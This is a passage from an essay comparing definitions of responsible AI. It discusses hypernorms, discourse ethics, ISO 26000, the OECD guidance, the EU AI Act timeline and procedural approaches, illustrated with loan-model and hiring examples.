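Donaldson and Dunfee look for principles on which religious, philosophical and cultural beliefs converge. They list eleven kinds of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, including a widespread consensus that it is universal, consistency with the major religions and philosophies, the laws of many countries, and the support of bodies such as the International Labour Organization. Three other kinds of evidence count against a principle, including evidence that following it would violate a widely recognised human right.

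Scherer asks why there should be eleven kinds of evidence and not ten or twelve, and what a manager should do when they disagree. The list gives no weights, so it doesn't settle whether a principle with strong support from religion and little from law is a hypernorm. Donaldson and Dunfee's own examples required a lot of personal judgement. Philosophers, religions and legal systems support truth-telling, yet Donaldson and Dunfee declined to apply it as a hypernorm to market researchers who conceal that a firm has hired them. They had called the process "relatively easy and noncontroversial", but in 2006 Dunfee conceded that some people applying the theory had had "nontrivial difficulties in identifying hypernorms".

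Scherer also worries about power, because international institutions and standards often result from struggles between opposing interests, and their agreement may reflect only which side won. The checklist is particularly exposed to this problem because two of its eleven items are global industry standards and the support of global business organisations, so companies help decide the limits they must respect.

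The same difficulty affects the application to AI. Bankins and Formosa adopt five hypernorms from a review of AI guidelines: AI should benefit people, avoid harming them, respect their autonomy, treat them justly, and make decisions that people can understand and for which someone is accountable. They argue that several such reviews overlap enough to suggest an emerging global consensus. But guidelines are evidence of what governments, companies and professional bodies are willing to publish. Whether most people across cultures share those judgements would have to be studied separately. The guidelines also differ greatly in length and emphasis. Among the official documents Bankins and Formosa discuss, the shortest has 766 words and the longest 22,787, and the European Union's puts much more emphasis on privacy than the American one.

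#### Too strong or too weak

Freeman and Harris think hypernorms pose a dilemma. If they are fixed principles that override everything else, Donaldson and Dunfee have brought back the abstract "view from nowhere" they wanted to escape. If they are minimal values that nearly everyone accepts, such as not harming innocent people, they are too general to guide anyone.

Freeman and Harris use the example of child labour. It seems to violate a universal right, especially when it keeps a child out of school or damages their health. But work on a family farm is different from work in a sweatshop, and some families need a child's wages to eat. Freeman and Harris suggest moving back and forth between the principle and such cases, revising whichever looks less convincing, until more specific principles emerge. The philosopher John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. The method is sensible, but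 it means that the hypernorm is only a starting point.

Bankins and Formosa accept that hypernorms for AI are thin and can conflict. A company might use sensitive data about its employees' performance and past course attendance to offer each of them better training. The training would benefit the employees, but using the data would reduce their privacy. The priority rules are not much help, because Donaldson and Dunfee designed them for conflicts between community norms, and this one is between hypernorms.

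#### From agreement to obligation

Even a perfect survey of moral beliefs would not establish what is right, because believing something is right doesn't make it so. Donaldson makes this point himself in a 2018 paper with Kim and colleagues. They criticise attempts to give machines good values by simply having them imitate human behaviour or opinions, including survey results. They also call voting "notoriously flawed as a moral tool", citing Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

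A consensus of religions, laws and business groups seems as open to this criticism as a vote. Donaldson and Dunfee reply that convergence is evidence of hypernorms but doesn't make them valid. They declined to say what does, describing themselves as "agnostic on the ultimate source of hypernorms". A manager can use convergence as evidence without knowing why it works, but will have trouble giving a reason to someone who rejects the norm.

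Kim and colleagues describe a test in which a person's reasons for doing something must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons does the same thing. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would tighten its security and the shopper could no longer get away with it, so their reasons would no longer make sense. Applying the test requires facts about the world, such as how shops respond to theft. The test could justify a rule against deceiving borrowers without a survey of people's opinions, although the justification would still come from a philosopher.

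#### Are hypernorms needed at all?

Mark Douglas argued in 2000 that Donaldson and Dunfee could drop hypernorms, because well-conceived priority rules would do the same job more simply. The hiring tool example seems to support this. If a company's staff are content to favour men but the country they work in condemns it, the rule that prefers the norms of larger communities gives the right answer without appealing to universal morality.

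The rule gives the wrong answer when the larger community is at fault. Under it, a company that treated black and white employees equally in a segregated state would have had to give way to the state. Douglas could reply that a well-conceived set of rules would prevent this, perhaps by treating humanity as the largest community. But then humanity's norms would override all others, which would make them hypernorms. Douglas is right that many disputes need no hypernorm, but the theory needs them for cases in which a whole society is wrong, because that is when a company most needs a standard from outside that society.

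### Who has to agree

In *Toward a political conception of corporate responsibility* (2007), Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo objected that Donaldson and Dunfee had reached their norms by imagining what everyone would agree to, then presented them as binding on everyone. In Scherer and Palazzo's view, such a norm remains a suggestion until the people it concerns have had the chance to accept or reject it, and nobody can establish that "in advance on the theorist's desk".

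They call this style of reasoning monological, because one thinker carries it out alone. The criticism applies to much more than hypernorms. Scherer (2011) also classifies Kantian duty ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics as monological in his lecture slides on the argument, *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility*. The test used to condemn the watch thief would presumably count as monological too.

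People can talk at length and still agree on something wicked. Scherer and Palazzo draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who doesn't think every agreement justifies what was agreed. Under his discourse ethics, a norm is valid if those affected would agree to it in a discussion they could all join on equal terms, honestly and without coercion.

Scherer explains why this is supposed to succeed where other justifications fail. Someone can always ask what justifies a moral principle, and then ask the same about whatever principle the answer relies on. The reasons go on for ever, run in a circle, or end when somebody stops giving them. Habermas starts instead from what people take for granted whenever they argue. Anyone who offers reasons already assumes that the other person may question them and that force won't settle the matter. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel added that a sceptic who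 says there are no universal claims is making one. If they are right, the rules of fair argument hold in every culture, and people can use them to test all other norms.

Real discussions fall far short of this. In his slides, Scherer calls unlimited discussion with everyone affected utopian, because companies have to make a profit and remain competitive. He and Palazzo therefore settle for institutions that come reasonably close to the ideal. Their example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which companies and campaigning groups founded in 1993 after governments had failed to agree on standards for protecting forests. Its general assembly has separate environmental, social and economic chambers, so that no group can easily outvote the others. In *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation* (2006), Palazzo and Scherer had argued that a company could no longer earn its legitimacy just by obeying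 national law and meeting stable social expectations, because globalisation had weakened both. Some people go further and define responsibility as participation.

Donaldson (2016) largely accepted the criticism in *Donaldsonian Themes*, a commentary replying to Scherer that appeared in print in 2017. He admitted that he and Dunfee had "neglected discursive requirements" and had said little about how people take part in public reasoning. He now thought the best procedures for finding principles would include employees' voices and dialogue with other people a business affects. But he also wanted the conversations to "pause from time to time". A company can't make a decision while every principle behind it is still under discussion, and it can reasonably rely on a list of principles that an earlier discussion produced.

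### A list that the company signs

Markus Scholz, Gastón de los Reyes and Craig Smith built on this idea in 2019. In their revision of the theory, a company publicly commits itself to a "hypernorm portfolio", a set of norms that many parties have negotiated. Managers can then read the norms in a document and no longer have to guess where the world's religions and philosophies converge.

Not every negotiated document can supply a hypernorm, because a hypernorm has to apply to every kind of business. People from every kind of business, and those whom they affect, should therefore have helped to write the document. Dirk Ulrich Gilbert and Michael Behnam had earlier proposed the Forest Stewardship Council as a model, but its principles are about forests. They give no guidance to a technology company that collects and sells data about its users, and nobody from that industry or among those users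 helped to write them.

Scholz and colleagues' main candidate is ISO 26000, a voluntary standard on social responsibility that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2010. Representatives of governments, industry, labour, consumers and campaigning groups negotiated it over five years, and ISO took steps to reduce differences in bargaining power between them. The standard asks organisations of any size, in any industry or country, to respect human rights and to look actively for harm they might do to those rights. It also advises them not to supply anyone who would use their products to commit abuses. A seller of facial recognition software could apply this advice directly.

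Scholz and colleagues call its norms only "arguably justified", because no real negotiation fully meets Habermas's conditions.

#### Bank of America

Scholz and colleagues alter a real case to show how a portfolio would work. In a 2013 order, the US Department of Labor found that Bank of America had used unfair and inconsistent criteria in hiring and had turned away qualified African American applicants for teller and clerical jobs. The case had begun twenty years earlier with a routine review of the bank's offices in Charlotte, North Carolina.

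Scholz and colleagues assume that the practice was plainly discriminatory and imagine that the bank had committed to ISO 26000. A manager who checked the standard would have found that it requires respect for human rights and forbids discrimination, which would have been enough to stop the practice. The manager wouldn't have needed to weigh discrimination against other aims or consult anyone, because the consultation had already happened when the parties negotiated the standard.

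This account is convincing, but it deals with an easy case. Many discriminatory practices never mention race, and Scholz and colleagues note that companies readily find other categories to use in its place. A bank's loan model, for example, might not receive an applicant's race but could use their postcode to similar effect. Here the duty to look for harm is probably more useful than the ban on discrimination, because it requires the bank to test how the model affects different groups, not just check which data went into it.

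#### Companies that sign nothing

A portfolio binds a company firmly because the company chose it, but this is also the revision's main weakness. Donaldson and Dunfee's hypernorms were supposed to bind everybody. Scholz and colleagues admit that a company could reasonably deny that ISO 26000 binds it if it neither helped to negotiate the standard nor signed up to it, and the lender that wants to exploit careless borrowers will presumably not sign up.

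They reply that a company with a weak portfolio, or none, will have more to explain when people challenge its conduct. They also reply that unwritten hypernorms may still exist, so refusing to sign doesn't give a company permission to do as it likes. The second reply is true, but it brings back the original theory and the question of who can say what the unwritten hypernorms are.

The revision also gives some of the choice back to the company, since its managers decide which portfolio to adopt. This is still better than letting them write their own values, because they have to choose among documents that other people helped to negotiate, and outsiders can read those documents and hold the company to them.

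### What a negotiated norm can't do

Scholz and colleagues agree with Donaldson and Dunfee that a hypernorm can forbid conduct. But they reject the "if" half of the decision rule, under which a company's conduct is legitimate as long as it breaks none of the norms in the portfolio.

They give the example of a bank whose portfolio follows American constitutional law. From 1896 the Supreme Court allowed segregation as long as the facilities were "separate but equal". Even that norm would have forbidden some things, such as openly giving one race worse treatment. The Court rejected the doctrine in 1954. If the bank had never updated its portfolio, it could have kept segregated lavatories and cafeterias in 1964 and truthfully said that it was breaking none of its norms. Nobody would now accept this defence, and the people harmed by segregation would have had good reason to reject it in 1896.

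A written list can be out of date or incomplete. Scholz and colleagues note that ISO 26000 gives no guidance on the ethical problems of using AI in human resources. A company's hiring system could therefore comply with the standard only because the standard doesn't address those problems. They argue that a portfolio may protect a company from the worst outcomes but doesn't guarantee its safety. In their view, a company keeps its legitimacy only as long as it continues to explain itself to the people it affects and listen to their answers.

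Under Donaldson and Dunfee's original theory, a bank whose loan model follows an authentic company norm and breaks no hypernorm has met every requirement. Likewise, under the two-part definition, a system that passes both parts needs no further checks. If Scholz and colleagues are right, the definition is better at identifying irresponsible systems than responsible ones. It can conclusively rule out a model that refuses women loans it would give to men with the same finances, but a model that passes every test may still commit wrongs that nobody thought to write down.

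Defenders of the original rule can fairly object that this means managers can never do enough. A harmless spelling checker seems responsible even if its maker hasn't recently consulted anyone. But the caution seems right for a system that scores loan applicants or job candidates. The people it affects usually had no part in setting the company's norms, and the written standards may not have caught up with what the system can do. The bank could still tell its customers which norms it tested the model against, when it did so and whom it consulted, and give them a way to object.

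## The view that public rules or open procedures should decide instead

Donaldson and Dunfee set limits on what a company may do but leave the company to work out what they are. In the version by Scholz and colleagues, the company also chooses which negotiated norms to sign. Some people want companies to have less say. One group would define responsible AI by public standards, meaning laws, treaties, official recommendations and technical standards from outside the company. Another group doubts that any list of standards can settle the hard cases, and thinks a company is responsible if it makes its decisions in the right way.

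### Taking the standard from public documents

In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) define responsible AI by public standards. Its design, use and governance must respect human rights, protect people from harm, and promote inclusion and the public good. The definition doesn't mention an organisation's values, so a bank's loan model could meet or fail it regardless of what the bank had promised or whether it kept those promises.

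Adeleke and colleagues take principles such as doing no harm from international human rights law and a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, rather than trying to find out what moral beliefs about harm most people share. They turn these principles into things a researcher can check. For doing no harm, they look at a country's policies on impact assessments and at whether its government uses AI in unacceptable ways.

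The index covers 135 countries. Local researchers gathered laws, policies and other public evidence, and binding rules score higher than voluntary ones. A country loses points if its government uses AI for purposes such as social scoring or biometric surveillance. The 2024 edition also considered what companies and universities were doing, but the 2026 edition counts only civil society organisations, partly to reduce the researchers' workload. Because the index rates countries, it can't be used to judge whether a particular bank's model is responsible. But its method shows what people who hold this view accept as evidence, which is mainly rules, bodies that carry them out and ways for people to get redress.

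All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Twenty-four specialists had written the first draft, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that the public then had three months to comment. The text is mainly for governments, which apply it voluntarily, but it also gives guidance to companies. One of its aims is to offer societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". BCG's definitions, by contrast, cover only how to develop and run AI systems.

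The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written more directly for business. It published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. All its members support the guidance, along with the EU and 17 partner governments, according to the OECD. A company that follows it takes six steps:

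1. Build responsible conduct into its policies and management.
2. Identify the harm its AI does or might do.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track the results.
5. Tell people what it has done.
6. Help to put things right where appropriate.

Most of this resembles the procedures at Microsoft and BCG. The last step goes further, and the OECD believes that other frameworks cover it less thoroughly. Under it, a bank that found its model had wrongly refused people would have to consider those people as well as fix the model. OECD Watch, whose members lobbied for stronger wording, considers the guidance useful but was disappointed that it leaves out many risks to people and the environment. The guidance is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it without paying a fine.

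### What the EU's AI Act requires so far

The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, its purposes include ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, improving how the single market works, and supporting innovation. The Act therefore has to balance protecting people against helping the industry grow.

The Act regulates AI according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring loan applicants, are legal but subject to detailed duties. Many everyday systems face no specific rules under the Act.

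Only some of the Act applies as of December 2026. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and from an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main duties now in effect are:

- eight of the bans, and a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI (since February 2025)
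- rules for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots (since August 2025)
- most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes (since 2 August 2026)
- a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent (since 2 December 2026).

Companies whose content generators were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that this extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties.

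The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. For a bank's loan model, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amendment that took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the affected uses. For AI in regulated products, the duties start in August 2028. The EU said it postponed them because national authorities and technical standards were not ready. The European bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

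Even in December 2027, the duties won't cover a private bank's existing loan model until somebody significantly changes its design. A bank that put a model into service in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting the duties, although it would still have to obey other laws, such as those on discrimination.

### Why take the decision away from companies?

A person applying for a loan has no vote on the bank's AI council, but can vote for the parliament that regulates the bank. This is the main argument for the legitimacy of public standards. It applies well to the AI Act, which an elected parliament and the governments of the member states passed. It is weaker for UNESCO's text, because some of the governments that adopted it don't hold free elections, and UNESCO itself acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate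 on AI ethics. Still, unlike a company's value statement, the text had to satisfy governments with very different interests.

Public standards also give people equal treatment, because the same rules cover every CV-screening system. This matters to job applicants who cannot choose which system screens them. Public standards can also benefit companies. A bank that pays to test its model for bias is less likely to lose business to a careless rival if the law requires both to test.

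Legislators can settle some conflicts that general principles leave open. To find out whether a loan model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank may need to know its applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law protects. Principles of fairness and privacy don't determine which should give way. The EU's 2026 amendment widened an exception that lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. People can disagree with this compromise, but it gives every bank in the EU the same rule to follow.

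Regulators can then enforce the rules. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can inspect companies and fine them. To make a company cooperate, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions and name the companies. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about a system through the regulators. By comparison, a client who finds that BCG has broken its code of conduct has nobody obvious to complain to except BCG. Adeleke and colleagues similarly consider governments' commitments insufficient without oversight and ways for people to seek redress.

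### Is obeying the rules enough?

Critics object that the law sets only a minimum. When the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, it contained no specific ban on apps that generate fake nude pictures of real people. That ban took effect only in December 2026. Hardly anyone would say that a company selling such an app in 2025 became irresponsible only when the ban took effect, though it may already have broken other laws, including criminal ones.

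The postponement raises a similar difficulty. If the Act's duties defined a responsible loan model, a bank whose model fell short would have become irresponsible on 2 August 2026, and it avoided this only because late technical standards delayed the duties. The EU also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to help staff learn. The EU wanted to spare smaller companies the burden, which may be good policy, but it doesn't mean their staff need to know any less.

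Defenders of public standards can reply that they never equated responsibility with avoiding fines. The requirements for high-risk systems are already public, so a bank can meet them early. Broader standards also fill some of the gaps in the Act, and UNESCO's emphasis on human dignity counted against the fake nudes in 2021. This is a good reply, but it gives up some of the advantages of law. UNESCO's text is general and voluntary, so a company that uses it to go beyond the law has to interpret it, and no regulator will confirm that the interpretation is correct.

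A law can also require too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for overregulation and for requiring too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also thinks the amendment did little except allow more time. If Raposo is right, a company could break one of the Act's rules without doing anything most people would condemn.

Sometimes the government is at fault. As Adeleke and colleagues point out, governments both regulate AI and use it, which is why the index penalises them for unacceptable uses. An American bank that segregated its customers under the "separate but equal" doctrine would have been following a public standard. People who want public standards to define responsibility therefore need to put human rights above ordinary law, because human rights limit governments as well as companies.

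### When countries have different rules

A global company also has to know which public standards to follow. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* reports whether a panel of experts, assembled by the magazine and BCG, agreed that international codes and standards were aligned enough for global companies to implement responsible AI requirements across their organisations. Of the panellists, 72% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 11% agreed or strongly agreed, and the rest were neutral. The percentages fit a panel of 36 people, who were not chosen at random, so their reasons are more informative than the vote.

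Several panellists thought countries already agreed on principles such as fairness and transparency, but that problems arose over the details. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore noted that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of those terms, and worried that organisations would "simply pick the standards they like". Even the definition of AI varies. According to Ben Dias of the airline group IAG, the US and EU definitions include any machine-based system that can make decisions, recommendations or predictions, while the UK's is based on adaptivity and autonomy. The same loan software might therefore count as AI in one country but not in another.

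Other panellists did not accept this as an excuse. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai called waiting for perfect alignment "a cop-out", since global companies deal with complicated regulations all the time. Teddy Bekele of the food company Land O'Lakes, who thought alignment was incomplete, advised companies to follow the strictest standards. The magazine's article described legal compliance as "table stakes", the least a serious company must do. It recommended that companies compare the rules in each place they operate, set an internal standard and rely on widely shared principles where the rules have gaps.

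Shah is right that a bank doesn't have to wait for the US and the EU to agree before it tests its loan model. Following the strictest standard is also sensible when rules differ only in how much they require. If one country requires a bias audit every year and another requires one every two years, the bank can do one every year. But this doesn't work when rules conflict. A strict privacy rule might forbid the bank to collect the data on ethnicity that a strict anti-discrimination rule requires it to analyse.

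The OECD's guidance may help here because it shows how each of its steps relates to provisions in other frameworks, but the company still has to choose between those provisions when they conflict. The magazine also advised companies to adapt shared principles to "social, cultural, political, and commercial realities". A company that does this and writes its own internal standard makes much the same kind of decision as one that starts from its own values.

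### Deciding responsibly without a rulebook

Dennis Hirsch and the philosopher Piers Turner, both at Ohio State University, argued in a 2023 essay that companies should stop expecting a standard to make such decisions for them. The essay, which Ohio State News republished as *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*, draws on interviews with AI ethics managers. Hirsch and Turner reported that published principles had not been enough to decide particular cases, because people disagree about what justice or autonomy requires and the principles can conflict. According to an announcement by the university's Center for Ethics and Human Values (CEHV, 2023), Turner said professionals often wanted principles that would tell them exactly how to do the right thing, but "there are no such simple guidelines".

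Hirsch and Turner think a company should behave as a conscientious person would when unsure what is right, rather than do as it likes. It should find out how its AI affects people, keep up with research and public concerns, listen to a wide range of people, and take ethical principles seriously. It should then make a decision, knowing that it could be wrong. Ethics committees, impact assessments and conversations with outside critics help with this.

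Microsoft does many of the same things, but it uses its reviews mainly to apply principles it already has. For Hirsch and Turner, a company also uses the process to work out what it ought to do.

Hirsch and Turner used this idea to criticise OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that exposing the chatbot to the real world would reveal misuses that OpenAI hadn't thought of. Hirsch and Turner called this treating people as "guinea pigs in a risky experiment". Their complaint was partly about procedure, because OpenAI was relying on the public to find problems. But some problems do appear only after release, which is why Microsoft and BCG plan to monitor their systems. Hirsch and Turner were also appealing to the moral principle that it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent, which they did not get from a company's decision-making process.

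#### Four habits for researchers and engineers

Responsible research and innovation gives the process more structure. It developed partly from studies of the ethical and social effects of human genome research, and the EU made it a major part of its research programme for 2014 to 2020. In one common version, researchers should practise anticipation, reflection, inclusion and responsiveness.

A bank using this approach would try to foresee who might struggle with repayments before it built the loan model (anticipation). Its staff would question their own assumptions, such as whether past repayments are a fair guide to people in a town that banks have long avoided (reflection). They would discuss the model with borrowers and debt advisers (inclusion). They would also be willing to change or abandon it because of what they heard (responsiveness), since otherwise the other three steps would make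 no difference to the borrowers.

The EU no longer runs the approach as a separate programme, although its current research programme keeps some elements, such as public engagement. Critics complained that the terms were vague and that researchers on short contracts had little to gain from following them. Engineers with product deadlines may have the same objections.

#### How concerns get lost

A company can adopt these habits and still overlook a concern, even when its staff mean well. Do-Ngoc and Carmel use their interviews about anti-trafficking systems to show how this happens. They argue that responsible AI develops through daily work in particular institutions, not just through applying settled principles. For a concern to affect a system, somebody has to notice it, judge it important and have the means to act on it. The result then has to become a lasting part of the system.

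Concerns got lost at each of these points. When the researchers asked one investigator whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another understood the worry about privacy but thought protecting data above all else got in the way of finding exploited people. A developer wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for assessing forced labour, but the fellowship provided no money for it. Someone else built a model that gave more weight to protecting vulnerable people, but few organisations adopted it.

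Other concerns did change what developers built. One organisation made a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation, and its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. So they left out user accounts, collected no IP addresses, made sessions reset after two hours of inactivity and added a button for leaving quickly. Nobody could have worked out the need for that button from the word "privacy" alone, without knowing something about the users' lives.

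In another project, frontline staff supported collecting photographs of workers, but the team refused because the risk of harm was too great. An auditor could not see this decision in the finished tool, so Do-Ngoc and Carmel want developers to record the options they rejected and why. They think a checklist alone may be too rigid for choices like these, and recommend lasting arrangements that let affected people influence the design.

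Their own study included no survivors or exploited workers and relied on what developers and other professionals said about their work. It can show why the designers added the quick-exit button, but not whether the button has protected anyone.

### Can a good procedure approve a harmful system?

A bank could do everything Hirsch and Turner recommend and still do its customers serious harm. Suppose it investigates the likely effects of lowering the cut-off in its loan model, consults borrowers, takes outside advice and approves the change in good faith. Unemployment then rises unexpectedly and thousands of customers default. If responsibility depends only on procedure, the bank acted responsibly and its loan model counts as responsible AI despite the defaults.

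Supporters can answer by separating the decision from its outcome. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy has harmed the patient but hasn't been negligent. Supporters can add that the procedure doesn't end when the bank approves a system. The bank also has to monitor the model and respond to what it finds, and under the OECD's guidance it should help put right any harm. If it kept using the same cut-off after defaults began to rise, it would be failing to follow its own procedure.

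This answer works for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it is much weaker when decision-makers foresee the harm and accept it. Suppose the bank's committee learns that the new cut-off will push one borrower in fifty into serious debt. After listening to many borrowers who want easier credit, it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm. Everyone may have had a fair hearing, but the borrowers who will end up in debt could still have a legitimate complaint. Discourse ethics would require everyone affected to agree freely to the norm, and no bank's consultation will achieve that. The bank also chooses whom to invite. Do-Ngoc and Carmel warn about "participation washing", in which a company seeks people's knowledge but doesn't let it influence the decision.

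Hirsch and Turner's better answer is that procedures are not enough by themselves. They expect that laws will eventually have to provide "substantive benchmarks", and see responsible decision-making as a way to start and to learn what those laws should contain. Their view therefore conflicts less with public standards than it first appears to.

Some laws already combine fixed rules with procedures. The AI Act bans certain practices outright, so no ethics committee in the EU can approve them, but for high-risk systems it relies heavily on procedures such as risk management. New York City requires companies to audit hiring systems for harmful bias before using them. Similarly, a law could forbid loans that a bank expects to ruin the borrower, and the bank could use consultation and testing to decide what the law leaves open. But legislators may take years to agree on a standard. Until then,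 even a bank with an excellent procedure needs some idea of which harms are unacceptable, and it will probably have to get that from shared morality.

### Who decides, and what counts as failure

| View | Who decides | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Company values set the standard | The company's leaders, and staff who apply its values | The company acts against its own values |
| Shared morality sets limits | The company's members, within the limits set by hypernorms | The company violates a hypernorm or one of its own legitimate norms |
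| Public standards define responsibility | Legislators, governments and standards bodies | The company violates a right or rule, whatever its intentions |
| Responsible procedures define responsibility | The company, after involving outsiders and the people it affects | The company doesn't look for harm, or ignores what it learns |

If a bank's loan model meets every public standard but nobody there ever checked, the bank passes on the third view and fails on the fourth. The result could be reversed for a bank that consults widely and tests its model carefully but misreads a new regulation.

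## The view that the definition is too vague to guide anyone

Some critics think the two-part definition is worded so loosely that a bank could use it to justify either approving or rejecting the same loan model, whoever made the decision. They therefore think it is premature to argue about who should decide whether a system is responsible.

### Vague, ambiguous or underspecified

Critics usually call the definition "vague", but the word covers several faults that need different remedies. Strictly, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. For example, "bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

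An ambiguous term has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. An underspecified statement has a clear meaning but leaves out a detail. If someone with three sisters in three cities says they are visiting "one of my sisters", every word is clear, but nobody can tell which city they are going to. A rule is underspecified if it omits something people need to apply it, such as the due date in a rule that fines late payment.

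Vagueness is the least serious of these faults because it still leaves clear cases decidable. A man with no hair is bald, and a loan model that targets people who misread contracts is exploitative, wherever the lines are drawn. Ambiguity and underspecification can leave even a simple case undecided, because two people may apply different tests without realising it.

These faults are hard to detect by reading a text on its own. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, instead measure how much people disagree when they apply the text to particular cases. They created 20 policies, some of which sounded decisive but divided their simulated readers. AI models that rated the policies directly for ambiguity ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Dong and colleagues designed the policies to cause this mistake, so the result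 shows that clear-sounding wording can mislead, but not how often it does.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

#### "The organisation's values"

"An organisation's values" can mean the values its board approves, those most of its staff hold, or those its conduct shows. BCG's Tad Roselund told VentureBeat that the chief executive and other top managers "set the tone for an organization", which favours the leaders' values. Donaldson and Dunfee would look instead at what most members of the organisation do.

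Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to replace the employees who phone customers in arrears. The board values efficiency and approves of the change, but most of the staff believe that people who can't pay should be able to talk to a human being. The chatbot fits the board's values but violates the staff's. An engineer can't tell from the word "values" which of the two is meant, so somebody has to choose.

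#### "Widely shared"

The definition doesn't specify which groups and cultures to count when working out what most people believe, or whether each of them has to agree. "Widely" is also vague, since there is no obvious percentage at which a view becomes widely shared.

Suppose a shop installs cameras that recognise known shoplifters, and the public divides into two groups of equal size. The cameras often misidentify members of one group, and 90% of that group think using them is wrong. Only 40% of the other group agree. Overall, 65% of the public condemn the cameras, so they violate shared morality if a simple majority is enough. If a majority of each group must agree, the cameras do not violate it. Requiring wider agreement therefore leaves the shop with fewer moral limits.

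Researchers who need to decide whether a view is shared set a rule for it. Dong and colleagues studied online discussions in which people had split into two opposing groups, and scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it less. The judgement against the cameras would score 40%. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for AI. The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups they had identified. A company could adopt a similar rule, though a survey of Americans can't establish what people think across cultures.

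#### "Fit"

A system might fit a value by promoting it or merely by not violating it. Suppose a bank values wider access to credit. Its new model lends to 2,000 more people on low incomes each year, but automatically refuses 50 seasonal workers whom the old model would have accepted. The new model fits the bank's value if fitting means promoting it overall, but not if fitting means never violating it.

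The bank's spam filter gets the opposite results. It doesn't violate the value, but it doesn't improve access to credit either. It would be silly to call the filter irresponsible for that reason, so "does not violate" is the more sensible reading for most systems. However, this reading makes the definition very easy to meet for companies with undemanding values.

The definition also leaves open what to do about systems that the values don't address. Dong and colleagues imagine a school rule that students can't use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't forbid this, but a reader might hesitate to say that it permits it. The researchers therefore ask people both whether a policy permits something and whether it prohibits it, and average the answers. But a company must either release a product or not, so it has to decide whether to treat a product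 that its values don't address as permitted.

#### "Both"

Shared morality can rule out a system that the company likes, but the definition omits what to do when every option fails one part.

Suppose a bank has promised never to pass on customers' data without their consent. Its fraud model then detects that a carer is emptying an elderly customer's account. Most people would want the bank to alert the authorities, which would break its promise. If the bank's values and shared morality carry equal weight, the model is irresponsible whether or not it alerts the authorities. If shared morality takes priority, a model that alerts them is responsible.

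#### "AI"

The definition doesn't specify whether to judge the model, its use or the company. Suppose a bank has a model that accurately predicts which customers will run out of money before payday. The bank could use the predictions to waive their overdraft fees or to sell them expensive loans. A reviewer who looks only at the model might approve it either way, while a reviewer who looks at its use would reject the plan to sell loans.

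Sceptics of AI ethics also disagree about who is ethically responsible. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, argues that the ethical actor is the individual who helps to develop the AI, and that this person's conscientiousness is what matters. Sifakis attributes responsibility to developers and the organisations that build and run the systems, and gives the example of a Tesla driver who died after the car's Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry. The failure showed that the system was unsafe, but not that it had made an unethical choice. Any ethical questions were about the people who designed, released and supervised it.

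Sifakis's answer is more useful to the bank. A conscientious developer could build the payday model without knowing how the marketing department planned to use it. The bank knows or can find out, so it makes sense to judge each use and hold the bank accountable for it.

### A standard that companies can hardly fail

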